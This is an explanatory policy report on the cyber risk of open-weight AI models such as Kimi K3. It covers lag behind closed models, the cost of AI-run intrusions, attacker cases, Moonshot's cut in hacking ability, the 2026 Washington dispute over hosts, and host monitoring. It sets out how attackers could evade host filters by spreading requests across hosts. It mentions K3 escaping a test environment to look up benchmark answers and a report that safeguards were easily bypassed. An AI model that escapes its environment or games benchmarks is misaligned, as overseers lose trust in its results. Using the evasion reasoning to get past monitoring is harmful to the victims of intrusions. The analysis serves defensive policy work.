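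CyScenarioBench gives a rough idea of how quickly open models follow closed ones. No publicly evaluated model had solved any of it by the end of 2025. Closed models began solving parts of it in early 2026, and K3 followed within months. Irregular thinks the remaining gap is less about knowledge of hacking than reliability over a long operation, which is consistent with K3's one success in ten on the simulated network.

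AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published before K3's weights came out, measured the lag more systematically. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On simulated networks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. It treats the simulated-network result as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than short tasks.

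The lag in general ability is similar. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index when it came out in April 2026, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from the previous November, scored 153.5. But the lag can be longer for a particular skill, and it can vary even within hacking, as K3's failure to complete a single ExploitBench attack shows.

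AISI considers the lag useful because it gives defenders time to find and fix flaws with the best closed models before attackers get equally capable models without the same safeguards. If hardware needs kept most attackers from running a new open model when it came out, defenders would have longer than four to seven months.

### The argument from cost

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives the clearest version of the argument that running costs make open weights less dangerous. For years, AI companies improved their models mainly by spending more on training. They then found that they could also improve the answers by letting a model do much more computation on each question. Ord offers a rule of thumb for comparing the two:

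**effective scale = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of computation per task**

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so doing 100 times as much computation on a task is an increase of two orders of magnitude. The formula counts this as 1.4 orders of magnitude of training computation, so it helps about as much as multiplying the training computation by 25.

The developer pays for training, but whoever uses the model pays for the computation on each task. If most of a model's ability comes from that computation, the weights alone are worth less. Ord concludes that such open-weight models would be less useful to honest users and would also do less to spread dangerous abilities. A thief who stole a closed model's weights would still have to pay to run the model. Running it at the scale on which companies use leading models would cost far more than the thief had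 saved on training.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) looks at the cost of training instead. Better chips and algorithms make it cheaper every year to train a model of a given ability. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. More people can therefore afford the same ability over time, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. The same improvements also let the richest developers build better models with their larger budgets, which they call the performance effect. The richest developers are therefore likely to encounter a new dangerous ability first, and everyone else gets it later.

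On this account, high costs delay misuse but don't prevent it. The paper also points out that a developer can end the delay immediately by publishing a model's weights, because everyone else then gets the trained model for free. Once Moonshot released K3, an attacker only had to pay to run it.

An attacker who buys access through an API pays a tiny share of the cost of holding K3 in memory, but still pays for the computation on every token. Ord's argument is about computation, so it also applies to hosted models. The argument based on K3's size applies only to attackers who want to run their own copy.

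### From a few answers to a thousand intrusions

Some harms need very little computation. Suppose someone wants 20 long answers about a dangerous weapon, each of 2,000 tokens including the model's reasoning. They would cost 60 cents at the rate of $15 per million output tokens in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Pricing Explained*. Even the very slow cluster of 32 H100s that Hyperstack rented would produce them in about two hours, for roughly $120. Hardware needs therefore don't prevent this kind of harm, which depends on whether the model can answer accurately and doesn't refuse, and whether the person has the materials and skill to use the answers.

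CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than US models, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the result is weak evidence of how much they would help.

An intrusion takes far more tokens. An attempt that used the institutes' full limit of 100 million tokens would cost about $66 at Moonshot's prices. Most of those tokens are input, because a program running a model on a long task resends the task's history with every request. Nvidia's agent tests of K3 used 64,000 input tokens (90% cached) and 400 output tokens per request, and at that size 100 million tokens cover about 1,550 requests. Moonshot charges $0.30 per million cached input tokens and $3 per million new ones, so the attempt would cost $27 for cached input, $30 for new input and $9 for output. AISI estimated that an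 attempt of the same length would cost $85 with Claude Opus and $46 with GLM-5.2, which suggests that $66 is about right.

The attacker could also rent the 32 H200s that Nvidia used for these tests for $123 an hour. At the speeds Nvidia measured, one attempt would take almost six hours, plus the time the attacked computers took to respond.

| How the attacker runs K3 | Cost of one attempt |
|---|---|
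| Through Moonshot's API, with most input cached | $66 |
| Through Moonshot's API, with no caching | $307 |
| On 32 rented H200s, four attempts at once | about $180 |
| On 32 rented H200s, one attempt at a time | about $730 |

An attempt on a private copy costs about three to eleven times as much as one through the API with caching. That is still only hundreds of dollars, because an attacker needs the hardware for just an afternoon and can rent it. Buying a system of the size Moonshot recommends would cost millions.

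K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts. If that is its true success rate, a complete attack on a network like the test one would cost about $660 through the API, including failed attempts. But ten attempts are too few to estimate the rate reliably. It could be below 1% or above 40%, so the cost of a success could be anywhere from about $150 to more than $20,000. Attempts that fail early would also cost less, because they would use fewer tokens than the limit.

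The host Doubleword charges half as much for K3 if it may take up to 24 hours to return an answer. This would suit someone who wanted a model to look for flaws in thousands of files, but it is no use for an intrusion, where each step depends on the result of the one before.

Hardware starts to matter when an attacker wants to run a thousand intrusions at once. On Nvidia's most optimistic figures, 16 GB300s can handle 36 requests at a time, so a thousand simultaneous attempts would need about 450 of these chips. Renting them at the price of a B300 would cost around $3,200 an hour. Few criminals could find that many of the newest accelerators at short notice, and a customer who asked for them would attract attention. Through the API, a thousand attempts would cost about $66,000, and the host could notice them.

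But an attacker in less of a hurry could use a single 16-chip system and run the thousand attempts in batches of 36. That would take about five and a half days and cost around $15,000 in rent, again ignoring the time the targets took to respond. Limited hardware slows a campaign more than it limits the final number of victims. The delay still helps somewhat, because defenders who see the first attacks can warn others and fix the flaw. Pilz and colleagues make the related point that large AI companies could run many more copies of a model for defence than an attacker could for offence.

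Extra computation doesn't always help an attacker either. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of the simulated attack and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to follow a long plan. Using more tokens within the limit didn't get it past that point, so an attacker would have done better to wait for another model.

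The price of a given level of skill is also falling quickly. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI found that Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. On another set, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro, released five months later, cost 28 cents. This is the access effect in the cost of running a model instead of training it. The figures use the developers' advertised prices in July. DeepSeek raised its prices in August, but even a fourfold increase would leave V4 Pro at about an eleventh of the price of Opus 4.5.

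### Who the cost would stop

A state that wants to use K3 against another country can easily afford the few servers it needs, and if it runs a private copy, no foreign company sees its requests. But states also have the least to gain from K3. De Gregorio (2025) notes in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* that states already have considerable hacking ability, and expects them to use AI mainly to help their staff and speed up operations. Some can also build or obtain better models than K3.

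Organised criminals could probably afford to run K3 too. The smallest practical system, a node of eight B300s, rents for about $42,000 a month, which a group that extorts money from companies might recover from one victim. The difficulties would be finding a supplier that asks few questions and someone who can set the system up. A criminal group that already runs servers and writes its own malware probably has such a person or could hire one.

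Hardware needs are most likely to deter a person acting alone. Renting 32 accelerators for six hours costs more than many people would risk on an attempt that will probably fail, and running a model across several machines takes skill. But the same person could spend $66 on an API, if the host didn't stop them. De Gregorio's main worry about individuals is that models let people with basic technical knowledge carry out attacks they otherwise couldn't. These people have the most to gain from K3's help and are the least able to run it privately, so the hardware barrier is most useful against them.

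Even for people who can't run Kimi K3, the hardware limit is weaker than it looks, because they can run a smaller model. A compressed GLM-5.2 generates 3 to 6 tokens a second on four gaming cards. At that speed, writing the replies for one 100-million-token attempt would take 29 to 58 hours, and reading about ten million tokens of new input would add to that. GLM-5.2 got only about a third of the way through the simulated attack on average, and the compressed version may be worse. Still, someone could leave it running at home for a week. As better small models appear, the same computer will be able to do more.

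Legitimate organisations have already shown that outsiders can run such models on rented hardware. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on rented H200s, B200s and B300s, without using any host's API, and Irregular ran K3 itself. Both have money and expert staff, so their results are better evidence of what an organised group could do than of what an individual could.

### What attackers have used

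Public reports describe few cases of criminals running a large open-weight model on their own machines, and they suggest that attackers have mostly chosen easier routes. De Gregorio mentions Xanthorox, an AI system for offensive hacking that appeared on criminal forums in early 2025. Its makers designed it to run on private servers, so that no AI company could see what its users asked. Xanthorox is a clear sign of demand for private models, but the advertising is weak evidence of how well the system worked or how many people used it.

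In other cases, attackers used models that somebody else hosted. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in attacks on about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The group could surely have afforded to run an open model, but it chose a closed one whose use the maker could monitor. The same month, Google reported that APT28, a Russian government hacking group, had used malware in Ukraine that queried an open-weight Qwen model through Hugging Face's API, probably with stolen credentials. That model has 32 billion parameters and can run on a single accelerator, but the group still didn't run it itself.

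An attacker who uses stolen credentials doesn't pay for tokens, because the account's owner gets the bill. The requests are also harder to trace to the attacker. But the access is temporary, because the owner or the host can cancel the credentials once they notice the theft.

These cases all date from 2025, before K3, and the evidence is lopsided because Anthropic can see what people do with Claude, but nobody outside a criminal group can see what it does on its own servers. De Gregorio points out that an attacker with a private copy can switch off any watermarking and keep no logs, which makes it hard to trace an attack to a particular model. Private use could therefore be much more common than the reports suggest. Still, these attackers were capable, and two government-backed groups among them preferred a hosted model when they could get one. This would make sense if self-hosting is inconvenient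 and hosts' controls are not yet strict enough to make it worthwhile. Stricter controls might lead more attackers to self-host.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

On 23 October 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it had tried to make worse at hacking to limit misuse. The company said it had removed hacking-related material from the training data. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), it also removed such material from the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, while keeping general programming skills. Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would extend what AI can do in hacking.

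Moonshot had reasons to be careful. In August, K3 had drawn criticism for escaping from a test environment and looking up a benchmark's answers online (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). In mid-October, China had proposed export controls that would ban exporting AI technology for generating malicious software and restrict tools that use AI to find flaws. Moonshot hasn't connected its decision with either event.

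To measure the effect, Moonshot trained a similar version without the cuts, then used an in-house test to compare how well the two versions could find and exploit flaws in real software.

| Model | Tasks solved in Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released version still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. The cuts removed about a sixth of the model's improvement over K3. General programming skill seems to carry over into hacking so much that removing the obvious material has a limited effect. A developer that wanted a large reduction in hacking ability would probably have to accept a model that was worse at ordinary programming, which few customers would want.

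One advantage of removing the data is that the model has less skill to begin with, whereas training it to refuse leaves the skill in place. Someone with suitable data and enough computing power could train some of the skill back in, but that is more work than getting past a refusal.

Moonshot's stated aim is also modest. The version without the cuts would have beaten DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which was already available to download, and the released version falls just below it. If every developer only avoids going beyond the most capable model already available, the limit will rise whenever one of them ignores it. Moonshot also argues that open models help organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention. That is a fair point, and it implies that the cuts make the model less useful to defenders too.

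Moonshot released the weights on schedule. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that they were on Hugging Face and that Huawei had announced support for the model on its Atlas A3 and Ascend 950 systems. An independent test followed on 9 November, but it examined the model's safeguards, not its hacking ability. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found that the model almost always refused direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but that its safeguards were easy to bypass. The figures for the effect of the cuts still come only from Moonshot.

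Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with a much larger amount of further training. It is the same size as K3, so it needs the same hardware and about the same computation per token. Its score on Moonshot's hacking test rose from 33.3% to 81%, but an attacker would not need a larger machine to run it. Ord allows for this possibility, since a company can use heavy computation during training to produce better examples and then train the model on them. Users then get the improvement without doing that computation. Ord's conclusion about open weights holds only when users have to do it themselves.

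A model that needs less hardware can still be better at hacking. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did better than K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's test, although its weights take up about 510 GB, a third as much as K3's. It fits on one node of eight H100s, a type of server that has been sold for years.

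## The 2026 dispute in Washington: whether hosts can serve as a checkpoint

Most people who use Kimi K3 have to send their requests to a host, which could check them for signs of misuse. In 2025 and again in 2026, US officials considered limits on American companies that host Chinese models. American hosts were still selling access to these models in late November 2026, but the dispute raised the question of how much misuse they could be expected to police.

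### From July to December

Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that officials weighed several measures to limit Chinese models in 2025, before K3. The Commerce Department considered adding Chinese AI developers to its Entity List, which would have barred American companies from accessing them without a licence, and drafted rules based on its powers over supply chains. The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered a public warning. The White House considered an order that would have let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who worried about stifling innovation stopped all of these measures.

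Some of those officials had left by the summer of 2026. On 15 July, *Washington confronts China's open-source models* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that people in Washington had expected for weeks that the White House would act. Moonshot announced K3 the next day, priced far below American models of similar ability, and the calls for a ban grew louder.

Within about a week, officials were accusing Moonshot of theft. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, said the company had distilled Anthropic's Fable, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations were possible. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports both statements and notes that the administration was also defending open-weight models in general. Moonshot denies the accusation. The grounds for any sanction matter to hosts because a sanction for theft would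 stop them from serving K3 however carefully they monitored their customers.

On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging policymakers to avoid premature restrictions. By 2 August it had 235 signatories, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Google and OpenAI signed after abstaining. Anthropic did not sign. On 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights, Anthropic released a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

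The New York Times followed the argument inside the administration. It first reported that the White House preferred bans on particular models to a blanket ban, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. A later account, in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, says the options had included barring US cloud companies from doing business with Chinese developers of open models. After the technology industry protested, the administration turned to making American models more competitive.

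In early August, the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release. It covers only closed models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the White House did not plan to publish the text, which states that none of its provisions should restrict open models after their release. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies they might extend the framework to open-weight models.

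Congress has pursued narrower limits. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two proposals that were pending on 15 October, when no Chinese developer had yet been added to the Entity List over distillation. A House bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would stop federal agencies from buying or using Chinese models, or software built on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would ban models from ten Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, at the Department of Defense. The ban would also cover models derived from theirs by fine-tuning, distillation, quantization or merging, so a contractor couldn't avoid it by renaming a modified copy of K3. Neither proposal would stop a host from selling K3 to a private company, although a host with government customers might choose not to offer it.

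A few reports describe stronger action. The summary of *As Washington restricts Chinese AI technology* (李, 2026), an article in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, refers to a US ban on DeepSeek. The ban can't have been general, because three weeks later Bresnick, Dohmen and Feldgoise (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, counted at least 16 hosts based outside China, including Amazon, that offered DeepSeek's latest model.

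### The arguments for and against limits

The July letter argues that open weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions use advanced models without training their own or paying the highest prices. It says open weights also create competition among developers, hosts and chip makers, and give customers control over their data. The letter admits that a developer can't control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar ability to find flaws first. It adds that relying on a few closed models would leave everyone exposed if one of them failed.

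Much of this is true of K3 only because hosts exist. The letter describes open-weight models as ones that anyone can run on their own infrastructure, but few universities or start-ups can keep a node of B300s busy. If American hosts had to drop K3, the customers the letter is meant to help would lose most of the model's benefits, while a well-funded group with its own servers would lose nothing. The letter also calls for the government to expand access to computing power for start-ups and researchers, which would help more of them run models themselves.

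The July breach at Hugging Face is the best evidence for the letter's claim about defenders. Staff there turned to GLM-5.2 after American models refused to help. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* adds that Hugging Face ran the model on its own infrastructure, so no host's filter could have blocked the work. But one incident doesn't show whether defenders or attackers gain more. The intruder was an AI model, and a human attacker could have downloaded GLM-5.2 just as easily.

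In Anthropic's statement, Amodei also opposes a ban on open weights. Amodei's main worry is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than America's, perhaps in secret, and banning American companies from using open-weight models wouldn't prevent that. Amodei also worries about misuse because developers can hardly monitor open weights and can't withdraw them. Amodei argues that a ban wouldn't help there either, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

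Amodei rejects the letter's assumption that wide access favours defenders. In biology, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. He wants tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would determine whether a particular open model adds to the danger.

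The point about legitimate businesses is sound for the hosts themselves, but it doesn't cover their customers. A lawful host can still sell tokens to a criminal who pays with a stolen card. A ban on hosting would cut off that criminal, along with all of the host's other customers.

Mandatory testing would also rely on hosts for enforcement. If a Chinese developer publishes a model that fails an American test, the US government can't delete the downloads, but it can tell American companies not to offer the model. Just Security proposes requiring any model to pass tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control before it enters the US market, and letting the government remove it from the market if later tests find a flaw. China already requires developers to get approval before offering a model to the public there, so it would have trouble calling the idea unfair. The tests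 of K3 in July showed that governments can assess such a model before its weights are released. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global, including China, to work.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who has built open models, is less worried about today's models. In *Kimi K3: The open-weights escalation* (Lambert, 2026), he thinks that even Claude Mythos, Anthropic's strongest model for hacking at the time, would have done relatively little harm as an open release. But he expects later models to be much more dangerous and wants the strongest ones to stay closed for several months before similar open models appear. Like AISI, he values that interval as time to fix weaknesses. K3 seemed to have cut it to about three to five months.

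Lambert opposes limits on American use because they would leave American companies with closed models that refuse many security tasks, while attackers elsewhere used strong Chinese models to look for vulnerabilities in American systems. Heavy regulation could also convince people that the danger had passed when it had only been delayed by a few months. Lambert would rather spend money on government evaluators who don't depend on the AI companies.

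These views rest partly on judgement, as Lambert admits, because few public tests of hacking ability existed in July. The later jump in K3.1 Pro's score on Moonshot's own hacking test supports the expectation that open models will get stronger more than the relaxed view of current ones. Lambert and Amodei agree on more than the public quarrel suggested, since both oppose a ban and want independent testing. They disagree mainly about how much damage a capable open model could do now.

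All the companies involved have money at stake. Nvidia sells more chips when more organisations run models, Microsoft and Google sell access to open models, and Anthropic competes with those models. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* that David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Amodei acknowledges in his statement that a ban would have protected American AI companies from competition, which makes his opposition to a ban more credible. His support for a crackdown on distillation is harder to separate from Anthropic's commercial interest, because the main targets would be its cheapest rivals.

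### Hosting only with a guarantee

The 2025 proposal on hosting would have made American hosts guarantee security and pay if someone breached it. Public accounts don't define "security", and the rule would have worked very differently depending on the definition.

It might have meant the security of the host's customers. Some officials feared that Chinese models contain backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input. For example, a model might add a weakness to the code it writes when the prompt mentions a certain company. A host can test the model and keep its traffic inside the host's own network, so that it can't send data to China by itself. But nobody can inspect trillions of parameters and certify that no such trigger exists, so a host couldn't honestly promise that the model was safe.

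"Security" might also have covered harm that a customer does to someone else. If a criminal had used a host's copy of K3 to break into a company, the host would then have had to compensate that company. This liability would give hosts a strong reason to monitor requests, which a rule about backdoors wouldn't. But it would be hard to apply, because the victim would need to show which model the attacker had used and who had hosted it, and the attacker might have used several.

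Either version would favour large companies. A host with $20 million in annual revenue and a 10% profit margin earns $2 million a year, so one serious claim could put it out of business. Amazon could absorb the claim or buy insurance. Small hosts would probably drop Chinese models, and the market for K3 would shrink to a few cloud companies, each able to negotiate with Moonshot. Axios describes the measures of 2025 as attempts at de facto bans, and this one would have had that effect on small hosts.

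A milder rule could require hosts to take specific steps, such as checking who their large customers are and responding to reports of abuse, and protect hosts that comply from claims. Hosts could meet such a rule, and insurers could price coverage under it. It would also make sense to apply the rule to every sufficiently capable model, since an attacker has no reason to care whether a model came from Hangzhou or Paris.

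### Whom a US rule would reach

The proposal concerned US companies that host Chinese models. On a plain reading, it would have left most other ways of running them alone.

| Who runs the Chinese model | Covered by the 2025 proposal? |
|---|---|
| A US host selling tokens | Yes |
| A US company running it for its own staff | Probably not |
| A customer installing it on accelerators rented from a US company | Probably not |
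| A foreign host | No |
| A private user abroad | No |

An attacker who lost access to American hosts could turn to Moonshot's own API, which charges about the same. The attempt on a company network would still cost about $66 there under the rule. American investigators might be worse off, because they can demand records from a host in California but would have a much harder time getting them from one in Beijing.

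Washington can reach more hosts through chips. Bresnick and colleagues point out that American companies design nearly all the AI chips in the world's data centres, and that American-owned data centres rent capacity to hosts that serve Chinese models around the world. They worry about competition, because each such host helps Chinese developers win users and revenue. Hosts' dependence on American chips could in principle also support a rule on misuse. The government could license chips for foreign data centres on condition that their tenants monitor for abuse. A host could avoid the rule by using Huawei's chips, and enforcing it in dozens of countries would take far more inspectors than enforcing a rule on a few American clouds.

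### Compute providers as intermediaries

The idea of regulating AI through the companies that own the chips predates the quarrel over Chinese models. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues argued that compute providers could secure AI systems, keep records for governments, verify what customers were doing and cut off those who broke the rules. A few large companies own most of the chips, and they already have customers' billing records. These records can indicate how much computing a customer used and whether it was training or running a model, so a provider could help regulators without reading customers' files.

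The paper's method works better for training a model than for running one. Training a leading model takes thousands of accelerators for weeks, and very few customers use that many for that long. An attacker running a private copy of K3 may need only 16 accelerators for an afternoon, and thousands of ordinary businesses rent that many.

In a July 2024 report on open weights, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) concluded that the evidence neither justified restricting them nor ruled out future restrictions. It recommended that the government monitor the risks. The report covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters, which is a low threshold by 2026 standards. Meta's Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters, runs on one gaming card, and K3 is more than 90 times that size.

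The NTIA also noted that a developer who publishes weights gives up control over users and can't see what they do. For a model of K3's size, hosts can see much of what the developer can't, because most users need a host to run it. Nobody can see this for Muse Glimmer, because its users don't need a host. Regulators usually worry more about larger models because they are more capable, but among open models, the larger ones are also the easiest to supervise in use.

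### Checking who the customers are

A landlord or a host has to know who an attacker is to cut them off for good, because otherwise they can return under another name. In January 2024, following an executive order from 2021, the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. Companies would have had to collect specified documents when a foreign customer opened an account, and to check existing accounts too. The proposal also covered foreign companies that resell American cloud services. The department's export control bureau, BIS, compared the checks to those that other industries already carry out to prevent fraud and the financing of terrorism.

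According to *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on "Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities" and Artificial Intelligence*, by the law firm Akin, the services covered include those on which a customer can "deploy and run software that is not predefined". That clearly describes a company renting out accelerators, on which a customer can install anything. It fits a seller of K3 tokens less well, since the customer can use only the model that the host has installed. Under the rule, the company renting out accelerators would therefore have learned which host was using its machines, but no one would have learned who the host's users were. The rule also would not have covered American criminals, because it applied only to foreign customers.

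The checks would have burdened small hosting companies and honest customers. *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), from the i2Coalition, a trade association for hosting companies and data centres, notes that most of the association's members are small or medium-sized. A small company would have needed much the same system for checking passports as a large one, with fewer customers to spread the cost over. Honest customers would have had to trust another company with their documents, and some, such as journalists or dissidents working under hostile governments, have good reasons to stay anonymous.

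AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as proposed and not enacted in a March 2025 copy of its entry, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024). In January 2025, President Trump had revoked a second order that the proposal drew on, but not the 2021 order.

The November 2026 chip rule has since added a limited check of a different kind. From 2009, the government had treated renting out computing power over a network as outside its export controls, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. The new rule narrows that exemption, and Morrison Foerster advises data centre operators to review how they vet customers. But the rule concerns where the customer's parent company has its headquarters, and it applies only to very large amounts of computing. The 32 H100s on which Hyperstack ran K3 come to about 4%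 of the threshold. A criminal who rented that many through an American shell company would fall outside the rule on both counts.

### What a host sees and what a landlord sees

A host that sells tokens has to read the customer's prompt to run the model on it. A company that only rents out accelerators doesn't need to read the prompt. The customer installs the software, controls the machine, and usually encrypts the traffic to and from it.

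| | Host selling tokens | Landlord renting accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Requests and replies | Visible while the model runs | Not normally visible |
| Which model is running | Known | Often unknown |
| Amount of use | Tokens per request | Accelerators and hours |
| Who is paying | The customer, or a marketplace | The customer |
| How it can intervene | Block a request or close the account | End the rental |

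A host may be able to guess from power use and network traffic that a customer is running a large model, but a hospital summarising records and a gang writing malware would look much the same. The host could inspect the machine's memory, but it would lose its customers' trust, and recent Nvidia accelerators can encrypt data to prevent such inspection. Realistically, a host can help by knowing who its customers are and responding when a victim or the police trace an attack to one of its machines.

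The host has much better information, though it doesn't always know who the user is. A request made through OpenRouter may come from OpenRouter's account instead of the user's, and Microsoft's customers can reach K3 through Fireworks. One company may then know who the customer is while another runs the model, so a checkpoint depends on the two sharing what they know. For example, a marketplace like OpenRouter could attach the same anonymous label to every request from one user, so that the host can ask it to cut that user off.

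Software agents make filtering easier for hosts because they resend a task's history with every request. A filter can therefore check many of the previous steps in a single request, even if the host stores nothing between requests.

An attacker could hide the pattern by sending each step to a different host. But then no host would have the earlier text in its cache, so the attacker would pay full price for the input every time. At Moonshot's prices, that raises the cost of a full attempt with K3 from $66 to $307. The attacker would do better to stay with one careless host.

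### Policies, filters and privacy

Hosts' terms of service commonly forbid illegal use, but the ban does little unless the host looks for violations. K3's licence doesn't require monitoring, and the model's built-in safeguards are weak, so a host that wants to block hacking has to add its own filter, usually a smaller model that flags suspicious requests.

There is little public evidence on how well hosts block harmful requests. The comparisons of hosts by Artificial Analysis, Li and colleagues, and Moonshot don't record whether a host blocks them at all. A tester could measure this fairly easily by sending the same harmful requests to each host and to a private copy of the model, then counting how many more the host blocked. Repeating the test with legitimate security work would show how many honest customers the filter blocked.

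The closest figures come from Anthropic, which hosts its own closed models and has tried to stop competitors from distilling them. According to Zhou, Anthropic says its two-stage detection system wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of cases. The company also limited suspicious accounts' usage and changed how its models handle reasoning from earlier in a conversation. It says it banned tens of thousands of accounts and cut the amount of reasoning that outsiders could extract by 90% to 99%. So a determined host can make large-scale abuse much harder. But someone copying a model has to send huge numbers of similar requests, which makes them easier to recognise than a hacker who asks the same questions as a security team.

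When attackers are rare, even a filter with a low error rate will flag mostly innocent customers. Suppose a host has a million customers, of whom 100 are attackers. A filter that catches all 100 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others will flag about 1,000 honest customers, so about ten of every eleven flagged accounts will be innocent. If the host automatically closes every flagged account, it will lose some of the security companies that chose an open model because closed ones had refused to help. Reviewing the accounts by hand is more accurate, but it requires employees to read private requests.

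Anthropic called on other companies to adopt similar defences, arguing that distillers would otherwise move to services with weaker protection. The problem is much worse for an open-weight model, since an attacker can choose among many hosts for the same weights. If ten hosts each have a 90% chance of blocking a particular request, and their filters fail independently, there is a 65% chance that at least one will let it through. Filters built on the same software would tend to fail together, so trying many hosts would help an attacker less, but the same trick would work on all of them.

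Monitoring also conflicts with the privacy that many customers pay for. Companies with medical or financial records often demand zero data retention, meaning that the provider deletes prompts and replies as soon as it has finished with them. Mozilla lists this among the areas where closed models still lead, because their providers include it by default. A host that kept every request to investigate abuse would appeal less to these customers, and a thief who broke in could steal all the stored requests.

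An automatic filter can partly ease the conflict by scanning each request as the model processes it and keeping only the ones it flags. The host would then hold little data about ordinary users, but it would also have no record of an attack that the filter missed, which is the record an investigator would most want. Identity checks could partly make up for this by letting a host grant zero retention to a known hospital while refusing it to a new customer paying by prepaid card. The hospital would have to identify itself to keep its records private.
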